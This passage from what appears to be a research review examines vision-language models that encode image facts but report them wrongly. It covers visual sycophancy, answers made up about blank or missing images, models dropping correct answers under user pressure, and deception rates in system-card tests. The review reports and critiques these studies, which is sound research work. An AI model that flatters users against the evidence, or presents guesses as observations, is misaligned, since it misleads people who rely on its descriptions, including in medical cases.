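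Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tried to test readability and use together, with questions from POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture. For 200 errors by each of three models, Zhang applied the logit lens to a range of middle layers at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The right answer counted as readable if it was the top word in at least one of those layers. Zhang then used activation patching, replacing the activity at one position in one layer with activity from another picture, and checked whether the model's answer became correct.

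| Model | Errors with the right answer readable | Answers corrected by patching | Highest rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% | 0 of 44 | 8.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.5% | 1 of 50 | 10.6% |

Zhang concludes that the middle layers encode the right answer but that this encoding doesn't cause the model's final answer. The evidence for both claims is weaker than it looks in the table.

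The first problem is that the questions have only two possible answers. When a model wrongly answered "no", the right answer was readable 95 to 100 per cent of the time. When it wrongly answered "yes", the right answer was readable less than 5 per cent of the time. Middle layers that favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce the same pattern. In LLaVA, 74 per cent of the errors were wrong "no" answers, almost exactly the share of errors in which the right answer was readable. One could test for this bias by reading the same layers when the model correctly answers "no". If they favour "yes" there as well, a readable "yes" is not evidence that the model detected the object. This is less of a problem for Veikherman's colour questions, because a bias towards one colour would be right much less often.

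The patching test has a related flaw. Suppose a picture contains a chair and the model says it doesn't. To avoid simply copying in the right answer from another picture, Zhang required the other picture to have a different correct answer. Since the only answers are "yes" and "no", the model must have correctly said "no" about that picture. Copying activity from one run that ended in "no" into another is unlikely to produce "yes", whether or not the middle layers influence the answer.

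The samples are also small. No successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 7 per cent. Zhang also patched individual attention heads in Qwen and reports 12,600 attempts without a correction, although the stated 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs would make 100,800. Whichever count is right, the attempts reuse about 50 pairs of pictures, so they test many parts of the model on only a few errors. Patching one head in InternVL3 did correct 16 of 50 answers in a follow-up test, but replacing its output with random numbers of the same size corrected 7, so some of the effect probably came from disrupting the head.

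### Where patching does change the answer

A result in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Zhang may also have patched the wrong place. The researchers showed models pictures of things in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, then replaced some of the models' activity with activity from a picture of a yellow one. Patching all the visual tokens changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 51 to 84 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Patching only the last position changed it in at most 1 per cent, and patching all the text tokens in at most 2 per cent.

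At the layers they patched, the answer still depended on the visual tokens, and the last position had not yet collected the colour. Patching a single position would therefore have little effect even in a model that relies heavily on the picture. (Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also replaced every position at once, which changed 60 to 84 per cent of answers. This is less informative, because all the later layers then run exactly as they would for the yellow banana.)

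A patch can also fail because the model has another copy of the information. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced a picture with random noise but restored the text tokens' states from the original run. The model could then recover the correct answer, so the text tokens must have carried enough visual information by themselves. But when a second real picture was used instead of noise, the restored text tokens didn't override it, so they seem to act as a backup.

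The banana experiment is the best evidence here that models use what the visual tokens contain, but it turns right answers into wrong ones, so it doesn't show that the visual tokens contain a usable signal for blue when a model calls a blue banana yellow. For those errors, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues rely on two comparisons. Probes could read the colour about equally well whether the model answered correctly or not, whereas the gap between the final scores for the two colours predicted which models would answer correctly. The second result is nearly true by definition, since the model usually answers with the higher-scoring word.

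It would be more convincing to correct a model's wrong answer by changing how it processes the same picture. Veikherman and colleagues tried this by increasing the attention from text tokens to the object. In every layer, they multiplied those attention weights by about 7.4, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which their probes had found the evidence and 12 per cent of the other errors. It also made 4.7 per cent of correct answers wrong.

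The twofold difference suggests that the probes detect information the model can use. But about three-quarters of the errors with readable evidence stayed wrong. In some of these, the evidence may have been weaker than the probe suggested. In others, a lack of attention may not have caused the error. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that the deeper layers of several models often attend to the right part of an image even when the answer is wrong.

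*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) reports another way to recover lost answers, in cases where an image contradicts its accompanying text. Intermediate layers often favoured the answer that matched the image, but later layers replaced it with the one from the text. Changing the decoding method recovered some of the overridden answers without further training. These errors look like failures of reporting, since the image had already shaped a prediction before the text overrode it.

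### Answers about a black rectangle

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan gave nine open models 1,000 questions each, first with a photograph and then with a black image of the same size. Using the black image meant they did not have to decide what counts as evidence for the right answer. A model that detects the difference should respond that it can't see anything.

They applied three tests in order. The first is whether the black image registers. They took several statements, such as "The image is completely black", and measured how much more probable each became when the photograph disappeared:

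$$\text{LAD} = \max_a\,\big[S(a\mid\text{black}) - S(a\mid\text{photograph})\big]$$

Here $S(a)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in statement $a$, and LAD stands for "latent anomaly detection". A score above 1.5 counts as registering, meaning the statement's tokens became, on average, at least about 4.5 times as probable.

The second test is whether the photograph affects the answer. Hong and Quan compare the model's probabilities for each next token with and without the photograph, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. They average the divergence over the 30 per cent of positions where it is largest and require a result above 1.0.

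For the third test, a language model reads the response to the black image and judges whether it gives an answer or refuses.

In 5.6 per cent of cases, the black image didn't register. In 18.6 per cent, it registered but hardly changed the probabilities. In 28.1 per cent, it passed both tests but the model still made up an answer, which Hong and Quan call visual sycophancy. In the remaining 47.8 per cent, the model refused to answer. Models also made up answers in the first two groups, bringing the overall rate of made-up answers to about 47 per cent.

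The exact share depends on the cut-offs. Visual sycophancy rises to 35.8 per cent when the second cut-off is 0.5 and falls to 14.7 per cent when it is 2.0. The large differences between models are safer to rely on. Pixtral-12B showed visual sycophancy 71.8 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-VL-32B refused 98 per cent of the time.

The response text alone often gives no hint that the model has detected the blank image. Two people read a sample of the responses without knowing how Hong and Quan had classified them. In 20 of the 25 cases of visual sycophancy on which the readers agreed, the model answered directly with no sign that the image was blank.

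A simple probe on the models' internal states could distinguish a black image from a photograph with at least 99 per cent accuracy, but detecting that a picture is missing is much easier than encoding which lamp of a traffic light is lit. These tests therefore can't show whether a model that misreports the light's colour in a real photograph had encoded the right one.

### How the figure was once 75.9 per cent

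Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9 per cent and refusals at zero. The data were the same, but the third test was different. Instead of reading the response, Hong and Quan compared its probability with that of the best statement about the image being blank:

$$\text{CS} = S(\text{response}\mid\text{black}) - S(a_{\text{best}}\mid\text{black})$$

They assumed that any response to a black image must be made up, so if the response was more probable, they concluded that the model preferred a made-up answer to a refusal.

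However, the response was often itself a refusal, in the model's own words. The models chose the most probable token at every step, so their own wording was almost certain to score higher than the researchers' fixed sentence. Suppose a model's response, "The image you provided is completely black", has a typical probability of 0.6 per token and the researchers' sentence has 0.2. The difference is $\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.2 \approx 1.1$, so the old rule counts the refusal as a made-up answer. Of the 6,828 responses that reached the third test, 6,827 had a positive score, and 4,299 of those were refusals.

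| Model | Made up an answer about the black image | Visual sycophancy, old rule | Visual sycophancy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 70.3% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 95.3% | 40.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 79.9% | 71.8% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 32.0% | 31.9% |

The old rule gave its worst score to Qwen3-VL-32B, the model that made up the fewest answers. The earlier versions already included both numbers, so comparing them would have exposed the mistake. The correction also changed the rank correlation between accuracy and visual sycophancy across the nine models from 0.60 to −0.65, which means that more accurate models tend to show less visual sycophancy.

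Hong and Quan had checked the old rule by varying its cut-off. They found no refusals at any cut-off up to zero and took this as further evidence that models hardly ever refuse. Varying the cut-off could not show that the underlying score measured the wrong thing, but reading a few dozen responses would have. The same error is possible in any experiment that compares the probability of a model's own answer with that of a sentence the researchers wrote, including tests of whether a model privately "prefers" the truth.

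### The same model before and after training

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and many are no longer recent. A more serious limit is that almost all of the experiments examine models after training is finished, so they can't show what preference training contributed. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model may rely on general knowledge simply because it learns from far more text than pictures. If so, much of the gap between what models encode and what they report would exist before preference training.

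Qwen2.5-VL-7B made up answers after registering the black image in 25.5 per cent of cases, compared with 3.9 per cent for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Hong and Quan suggest that a change in the later stages of training restored refusals, but they acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from those of the other changes between the models. Their DPO runs compared one model before and after training, but they didn't probe its visual tokens.

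Some evidence suggests that training can change how a model uses visual information without changing how it encodes it. *Sophon* (2026) found that probes could read spatial facts from the final layer of every model it tested with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, although the models often failed to use those facts in their answers. Fine-tuning could fix this, and the improvement did not come from changes to the encoder. A reward for agreeable answers might do the reverse and stop a model from using facts it still encodes.

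Researchers could find out by running Veikherman's test on the same model before and after preference training. They would have to compare numbers of errors as well as percentages, because the share of errors with readable evidence can rise either when a model becomes less honest about what it encodes or when its perception improves. Suppose that before training, a model makes 120 errors on 1,000 questions, 80 with readable evidence and 40 without. If rewarding agreement adds 80 failures of reporting, the share with readable evidence rises from 67 to 80 per cent. If rewarding accuracy instead improves the encoder and eliminates 20 of the 40 errors without readable evidence, the share also rises to 80 per cent.

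The logit lens depends on how the model turns internal states into words, which training can change. Researchers would therefore need to train a separate probe on each version of the model and also apply the old version's probe to the new one. If only the old probe fails, the information is still there in a different form. If both probes fail more often, and the number of errors without readable evidence rises well above 40, preference training has probably damaged the encoding itself.

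## Why models agree with users who contradict the image

In most of the experiments on evidence that models encode but don't report, no user argued for the wrong answer. When a user does, models often give in. The usual explanation is that people preferred agreeable answers during training.

### What preference data reward

Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on text in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took pairs of answers from an Anthropic data set in which people had chosen the more helpful one, and labelled features of each answer, such as whether it was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it hadn't been trained on, about the same share as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. All else equal, people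 somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful answers.

A model's preferences for accuracy and for agreeing with the user favour the same answer when the user is right. They conflict if the user calls a red light green, and the model's answer then depends on which preference is stronger.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a later study, suggests that people don't simply reward flattery. It examines three preference data sets, including Anthropic's, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. The preference for validating answers varied with the subject, the user's openness to correction and how raters were asked to compare answers. A model could still learn to agree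 from cases where the user was right, and then agree with users who are wrong.

Even a small bias in the reward can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show how in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the idealized version of reinforcement learning they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward $r$:

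$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly training favours higher reward. If "green" always receives a reward $g$ higher than "red", training multiplies the odds of "green" by $e^{\lambda g}$. If $\lambda g$ is 2, the odds rise about 7.4 times. A model that agreed with the user 1 per cent of the time before training would then agree 7 per cent of the time, while one that started at 20 per cent would reach 65 per cent.

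The same reward therefore does more damage when the model is unsure. If a lamp is small or blurred and the model encodes its colour only weakly, a reward for agreement can change many more answers without changing the encoder. In experiments on text, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

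Uncertainty might also help explain why models give in more readily about images than about text. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the "sycophantic modality gap". The same gap would appear if raters checked text more carefully than pictures.

### When giving way is reasonable

A user may have been standing at the junction when the photograph was taken, so what they say about the light can be good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies. Bayes' rule gives an ideal standard for how far to move:

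$$\frac{P(\text{red}\mid\text{image, remark})}{P(\text{green}\mid\text{image, remark})} = \frac{P(\text{red}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{green}\mid\text{image})} \times \frac{P(\text{remark}\mid\text{red})}{P(\text{remark}\mid\text{green})}$$

Suppose users are right about traffic lights nine times out of ten, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A user is then nine times as likely to say "it's green" if the light is green as if it is red. After hearing this, a model that was 95 per cent sure of red should be 68 per cent sure and still answer "red". A model that was 80 per cent sure should fall to 31 per cent and answer "green". If the light was red, the second model would be wrong, but it wouldn't be sycophantic, because it gave the user's remark the weight it deserved.

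Most benchmarks test only false claims, so they would count this second model as sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025), a method for text models, offers a way to separate the two explanations by presenting an opinion first with no source, then as a third party's, and then as the user's. For the traffic light, a researcher could compare "I think it's green" with "another person who saw this photograph thinks it's green". If the user's opinion has a larger effect than the other person's, the model is probably deferring to the user and not just weighing testimony.

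Some results don't look like sensible weighing of testimony. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, a bare assertion of the wrong answer misled models 58 per cent of the time on average, while the same answer backed by a claim of authority misled them 45 per cent of the time. A reliable source should have counted for more. (The models may have treated the bare assertion as a fact supplied with the question.)

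A model can also change many of its answers when a user merely expresses doubt. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a frontier model 60 questions with medical images from the Italian state examination for doctors. They then asked whether it was sure and told it to reconsider carefully. This prompt gave no reason to prefer another option, but the model changed 62.5 per cent of its answers after receiving it once. When they repeated the prompt for ten turns, the model changed its answer 7.4 times on average.

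Models do respond to apparent evidence, though. The false claims in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time when they came with invented statistics, but only 40 per cent when they relied on extreme pressure. Some of what benchmarks measure as sycophancy may therefore be gullibility about evidence, which needs a different remedy.

### How often models give in about images

In *Towards Analyzing and Mitigating Sycophancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added misleading hints to ordinary questions about pictures. In one example, Qwen-VL said a traffic light was green, but changed its answer to red when the user was "pretty sure" it was red. Across five models, such hints lowered accuracy by 12 to 42 per cent on questions about whether an object was present. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), two models likewise counted three soccer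 players correctly, then agreed with a user who suggested there were two.

In *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when a user objects to their answer. Their benchmark, MM-SY, has 1,500 simple questions of ten kinds, each with four options. After the model answers correctly, the user asks it to choose a particular wrong option, in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone. LLaVA-1.5 gave in 94.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4V gave in to the suggestive and polite tones 31 per cent of the time each, and to the forceful tone 57 per cent of the time.

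In two pairs of models trained on the same data, the larger model in each pair agreed with users who contradicted the image about 10 percentage points more often. In the three models tested with repeated objections, even five rounds added less than 5 points to the rate of agreement, so most of the agreement came after the first objection.

Newer models still have the problem. *Talked Out of the Truth* tested models from five companies, each model only on questions it had answered correctly without pressure. The table shows results averaged across five kinds of pressure.

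| Model | Gave in when the question included the claim | Gave in when the claim followed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |

The highest rates were for yes-or-no questions about pathology images. When the user objected after the first answer, Claude gave in to the user in its reasoning 95.7 per cent of the time. But without pressure, the models had answered only 79 to 99 of the 150 pathology questions correctly, and guessing would get about 75 right. Claude got 94. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 38 answers and got the other 56 by luck. Giving up a lucky guess doesn't mean ignoring visual evidence, so the pathology results may reflect a failure to encode the image, or a lack of medical knowledge, as much as a tendency to agree.

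The models also wrote out their reasoning, which shows where it first went wrong. On clock questions, the first error was usually in the description of the image. This doesn't show that the model's perception changed, because the model writes the description and could get it wrong even if the visual tokens are right. Also, few clock questions met the requirement of a correct first answer (17 for Gemini, 9 for Claude and one for Mistral).

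To test whether the reasoning caused the wrong answers, the researchers took cases where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They restored the model's correct reasoning from before the pressure, kept the image and the user's claim, and had the model write only the final answer. This corrected 79.2 per cent of answers to mathematics problems with figures, but only 31.4 per cent of answers about pathology. In the mathematics problems, the pressure seems mostly to have disrupted how the models used the evidence. The many pathology answers that stayed wrong despite the correct reasoning look more like failures of reporting.

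### Whether having the image helps a model hold its ground

A model that relies on visual evidence should change its answer less often when challenged if it has the image. Felizzi and colleagues tested this by telling models that three specialists agreed on a different answer, both with the real medical image and with a white rectangle in its place. One model changed 94.4 per cent of its answers with the image and 98.1 per cent without it. A second model changed far fewer, but the image again made little difference (34.2 per cent with it, 36.8 per cent without).

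However, the test couldn't have detected much of a benefit. The first model gave in almost every time, and it could answer 38 of the 60 questions correctly from the text alone. Only four questions clearly required the image. The model abandoned its answers to all four after a single challenge, but four questions are too few to tell how well strong visual evidence keeps a model from changing its answer.

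Felizzi and colleagues also report that 99 of 100 changed answers went from right to wrong, and conclude that challenging a suspicious answer is harmful. But they had chosen the questions because the model answered them correctly, so almost any change had to be for the worse. A doctor who challenges a wrong answer might get a better one.

### Do models that hallucinate less give in more?

Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, report that models with better-grounded answers are more sycophantic. They tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,151 questions about medical images. After each correct answer, they told the model that a senior radiologist disagreed, that five radiologists disagreed, or that the answer contradicted official guidelines. Qwen3-VL had the best hallucination score but gave up its correct answer every time. IDEFICS2 had a much worse score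 but kept 30 per cent of its correct answers on one of the radiology sets.

Across six models and three data sets, the correlation between hallucination and sycophancy was −0.53 (p = 0.023). That p-value treats the 18 results as independent, although results for the same model are closely related. With one average per model, the correlation is −0.49, and six models would often produce one that large by chance (p is about 0.33). LLaVA-1.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it had the worst hallucination score on all three data sets and also gave in almost every time.

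Aranya and Desai's measures also help create the correlation. Their hallucination score measures how spread out the model's predictions are when the image is blurred, so a confident model tends to score well. Their sycophancy score gives more weight to answers the model was confident about before it gave in. For Qwen3-VL, which always gave in, that score on the first data set is 0.915, almost exactly its average confidence of 0.914. A confident model will therefore tend to look both well grounded and sycophantic. On that data set, the rank correlation between hallucination and how often the models kept their answers is only about 0.37, which is weak evidence with six models.

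Aranya and Desai suggest that training on human feedback might make models both more accurate and more obedient. They didn't compare any model before and after such training, so this is a conjecture.

In *To See or To Please*, however, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL refused to describe black images 93 per cent of the time. Reporting that a picture is missing and disagreeing with a radiologist seem to be separate abilities, and training that improves one needn't improve the other.

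### Sycophancy and the visual cortex

Shah and colleagues looked for a cause in the vision encoder. They used the encoders of 12 open models to predict brain activity in eight people looking at photographs, then tested each model with 6,400 false claims about images. If a model rejected a claim, they pressed it harder in a second message. Models whose encoders better predicted activity in early visual cortex, which processes edges and other simple features, gave in less often, with a correlation of −0.441.

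With 12 models, the usual test statistic for a correlation is

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{-0.441\sqrt{10}}{\sqrt{1-0.194}} \approx -1.55$$

which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.15. Shah and colleagues report a one-sided value of 0.071 from a permutation test, which is also above the usual threshold. They emphasize instead that a bootstrap confidence interval excludes zero, and that the correlation stays negative whichever model they remove. But bootstrap intervals can be unreliable with so few models, and the 12 reduced samples are nearly identical, so they provide little independent confirmation. Without PaliGemma2, the correlation weakens to −0.325.

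They also compared six brain regions with five kinds of false claim. Only one of the 30 correlations, between early visual cortex and claims that a visible object wasn't there, was significant before correction for multiple tests (r = −0.597, p = 0.040). Chance alone would produce an average of 1.5 such results in 30 tests. The p-value is above both the 0.0017 threshold that corrects for 30 tests and the looser threshold of 0.0083 that the paper uses.

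The sycophancy scores are also flawed because every claim was false, so a model that always disagreed would look perfectly resistant even if it never used the image. SmolVLM-500M rejected every claim at first. Three other models each accepted exactly 80.7 per cent of claims, which suggests that fixed answering habits, or the software that interpreted the answers, affected the results. A fair test would include true claims so researchers could calculate sensitivity and criterion separately.

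Some of the data point to the language model rather than the encoding, though a reliable correlation would suggest that encoding matters. SmolVLM-500M and the smaller SmolVLM-256M have encoders from the same family and similar scores for early visual cortex (0.350 and 0.329). But after the second message, the larger model had accepted 3.7 per cent of the false claims and the smaller one 98.6 per cent.

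Comparing finished models doesn't show what preference training did to any of them. To test the proposed cause, researchers could train an encoder to match early visual cortex more closely and see whether the model then resists false claims better.

### Whether remedies restore sight or teach stubbornness

Li and colleagues tried three ways to make models resist false claims. They prompted the model to be confident and stand up for what is right, trained it on example conversations with SFT, or trained it with DPO to prefer the right answer over the wrong one. Both kinds of training also included conversations in which the user was right and the model should accept the correction. Separately, they tried increasing LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image in its later layers, without training.

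The table shows how often each model accepted wrong and right suggestions. The next column shows how often each model found the right answer when the user said only that its first answer was wrong. In the last column, $d'$ counts accepting a right suggestion as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm.

| Model and remedy | Accepts wrong suggestion | Accepts right suggestion | Finds right answer itself | $d'$ |
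|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 94.6% | 98.6% | 3.0% | 0.6 |
| with prompt | 86.8% | 88.2% | 8.7% | 0.1 |
| with SFT | 25.4% | 42.1% | 24.6% | 0.5 |
| with DPO | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| with added attention | 64.4% | 67.0% | 10.3% | 0.1 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 90.6% | 98.6% | 33.0% | 0.9 |
| with prompt | 77.7% | 94.7% | 25.5% | 0.9 |
| with SFT | 18.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% | 0.0 |
| with DPO | 13.2% | 29.7% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

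Every remedy made the models accept fewer wrong suggestions, but none made them clearly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. After DPO, LLaVA-1.5 had the lowest sycophancy rate in the table, but it rejected almost everything the user said, including 98 per cent of valid corrections.

The values of $d'$ should be interpreted with some caution, because the right suggestions were all for questions the model had first answered wrongly. A model that had misread the image and relied only on what it saw would reject both right and wrong suggestions. A model could therefore reject a valid correction either because it resists changing its answers or because the correction conflicts with its misreading of the image.

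The column for finding the right answer helps to separate these, since a model that looks at the image again should sometimes correct itself without being told the answer. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 3 to 24.6 per cent with SFT but fell to 0.1 per cent with DPO. InternVL-1.5 reached 35.2 per cent with DPO. But a model that dropped its first answer and guessed among the other three options would be right 33 per cent of the time, so even that result is little evidence that the model looked again.

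#### Where the training acts

Li and colleagues argue that resistance arises in the later layers. They trained a probe on each layer to predict whether the model would give in. Up to about layer 11 of 32, the probes did similarly well on LLaVA-1.5 before and after training. In later layers, they did better on the trained versions, reaching an AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of about 0.75 at layer 31.

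This shows that the trained models' decisions became easier to read from those layers, but not that the layers produced the resistance. Because the probes predicted whether the model would give in, rather than what the image contained, they also can't show whether training changed how the models encode the image.

The attention experiment is a more direct test because it changes the model's processing. After SFT and DPO, LLaVA-1.5 attended more to image tokens, relative to text, in the later layers. Manually increasing this attention in layers 16 to 32 cut the rate of accepting wrong suggestions by 30 points. Increasing it in layers 1 to 16 lowered the accuracy of the model's first answers from 84.7 to 26.8 per cent.

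The later layers therefore affect whether the model gives in, which suggests that the problem lies in how it uses or reports visual information. The objection comes after the image, so the causal mask prevents it from changing the visual tokens. But attention weights add up to one, so more attention to the image also means less attention to the user. The rate of accepting right suggestions fell by 32 points, almost the same amount, as we would expect if the main effect was to make the model disregard the user's suggestions. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on first answers rose to 88.3 per cent, a small sign that it used the image better, but the same treatment lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy from 78.0 to 69.7 per cent.

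#### Remedies that ignore the user

Zhao and colleagues leave the model's parameters alone and change how it chooses words. Their method compares the model's scores for a neutral version of the question, $z_n$, with its scores for the user's leading version, $z_l$, and combines them as

$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_n - \alpha\,z_l$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.1. Suppose the log-odds of "red" over "green" are 3 for the neutral question and −1 after the user's false claim. The combined value is 3.4, so the model answers "red" even more firmly than it would have without the claim.

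The same arithmetic means that a valid correction makes the model surer of its mistake. If the lamp is green but the model slightly favours "red" at 0.5, and the user's correction lowers this to −2, the combined value is 0.75, up from 0.5. The method is useful for getting an answer independent of the user's opinion, but not for learning from a user who knows better.

*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* proposes judging the image again without the conversation, which has the same limitation. It also proposes having the model reason step by step from visible details. This reduced the rate at which models changed their moral judgements from 27.0 to 0.7 per cent on one set of images and from 61.0 to 2.2 per cent on another. But that rate counts every change, including corrections, so a model that almost never changes its judgement also almost never accepts a correction. Among the 13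 models tested, those that corrected more of their mistakes after a user disagreed also tended to abandon more correct judgements.

#### Teaching a model when to listen

Pi and colleagues found that ordinary SFT made models resist corrections even when the models were wrong. They then trained models to consider whether the user was misleading or correcting them before reaching a conclusion. This substantially reduced sycophancy without making the models excessively stubborn. The result is more promising than a low sycophancy rate alone, because it accounts for both giving in to misleading users and rejecting valid corrections. It doesn't show that the models checked the image, since they could have learned to recognize the wording of misleading remarks.

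Another option is to correct the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest penalty for agreement that would keep preference training from making a model more sycophantic. The penalty would leave any sycophancy from before that training in place, and it wouldn't teach the model to examine the picture.

To test whether a remedy makes the model use the image again, researchers could again swap the red light for a green one and keep the conversation the same. In both versions, the model has answered "red" and the user has replied that the light is green. A model that uses the image should keep its answer when the light is red and change it when the light is green. A stubborn model would say "red" both times, and a sycophantic one would say "green" both times.

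## When a false image description is dishonest

A model that calls a red traffic light green has made a false statement, but not necessarily a dishonest one. It may have encoded the light as green and reported that faithfully, which is an honest error. It may have had no usable evidence, perhaps because a lorry hid the light, and presented a guess as something it had seen. Its answer may not have depended on the evidence at all, so it would have said "green" whatever the light showed. Or it may have represented the light as red and said "green" anyway.

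To tell these four cases apart, researchers would need evidence from inside the model or from changing the picture.

| False description | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Honest error | The model's internal states indicate green, and its answers to related questions fit a green light |
| Guess presented as an observation | The internal states favour neither colour, and the answer gives no sign of this |
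| Indifference to the evidence | The model gives the same answer, just as firmly, when the lamp changes colour |
| Statement contrary to what the model represents | Red guides the model's answers to other questions, but it answers "green" to this one |

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar distinction in 1986 between lying and bullshit. He defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

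Developers tend to use a broader definition. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A guess presented as an observation will often meet this definition, because it implies that the model saw the lamp, but an honest error won't. Indifference is harder to identify under this definition, because if the model's reasoning never mentions the lamp, there is no reasoning about it for the answer to misrepresent.

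### Why a readable fact is not yet a belief

A model must have a belief about an image before its description can contradict that belief. A successful probe doesn't establish that the model has one, because the model may never use the information the probe detects.

For a model to count as believing that a traffic light is red, the state representing red should affect its answers to many different questions, as beliefs do in people. The model would answer that the car at the line should wait, that the top lamp is lit, and that the crossing traffic may have a green light. Researchers could patch in the visual tokens of a green lamp and check whether all these answers change together. If only the answer to "What colour is the light?" changes, the patched state is more like a label than a belief.

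Some people would reject the idea that a model can be dishonest. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argue that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and define a language model's bullshit by what its designers intended. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "effective belief" for how a model internally represents reality, and "effective intent" for which outcomes it prioritizes. These functional definitions are probably enough for a user. Someone who relied on a wrong answer about a traffic light wants to know whether the model had the right answer available, and whether it would have given that answer to someone with a different opinion.

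### What a comparison with internal states can reveal

Suppose preference training has changed the encoder so that it encodes red lamps near moving traffic as green. When the model describes such a lamp as green, its answer matches its internal states, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it. Asking the model whether it is sure wouldn't help, because its reply would depend on the same encoding. As in Siegel's example of the angry face, a user who already shares the raters' assumption might take the answer as confirming it.

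Finding this error requires checking the image without using the model. For a traffic light, a simple program could measure the colour of the brightest pixels or detect which lamp is lit. A person could also look at the image. A second model could answer the same question, but this helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the first model misreads 10 per cent of red lamps and the second misreads 5 per cent, both will be wrong about 0.5 per cent of red lamps when their errors are independent. If the same raters' preferences shaped both encoders, both could be wrong about up to 5 per cent, and at that maximum, comparing their answers would miss half of the first model's errors.

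When only the reporting is distorted, a researcher can detect it by asking a neutral question about the same image in a new conversation. If the model has a causal mask and the image comes before the text, the visual tokens are the same whether or not the user claims the light is green. So if the model answers "red" to the neutral question and "green" after the user's claim, the claim must have changed something that happens after the image is encoded. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals, although probes and patching can show more precisely where the claim overrode the visual evidence.

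A mismatch between a model's internal states and its answer doesn't prove dishonesty, because it also appears when the model encodes that an object is red but never uses that information.

### Questions about pictures that aren't there

Researchers can rule out poor image encoding as the cause of a false description by giving the model no image. If the model still describes an image in detail, it can't be reporting what it saw.

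OpenAI ran this test with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, after removing all the charts. Its reasoning model o3 gave deceptive responses 87 per cent of the time, and the newer gpt-5-thinking only 9 per cent. OpenAI had trained the newer model for this situation by removing important content, including images, from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task.

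The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers many kinds of unanswerable question. There, gpt-5-thinking recognized 53 per cent of the cases where it should have declined to answer, compared with 44 per cent for o3. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests the model learned to notice missing inputs more than it learned to avoid inventing answers in general.

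Even the narrower lesson didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the test four months later with two newer models.

| Deception rate | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer", where GPT-5.2 put following the instruction ahead of declining to answer. That can't be the whole explanation. The format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 was 20 points worse even when the format was lenient. (OpenAI counted any attempt at an answer in this version of the test, so these figures may not be comparable with the earlier 9 per cent.)

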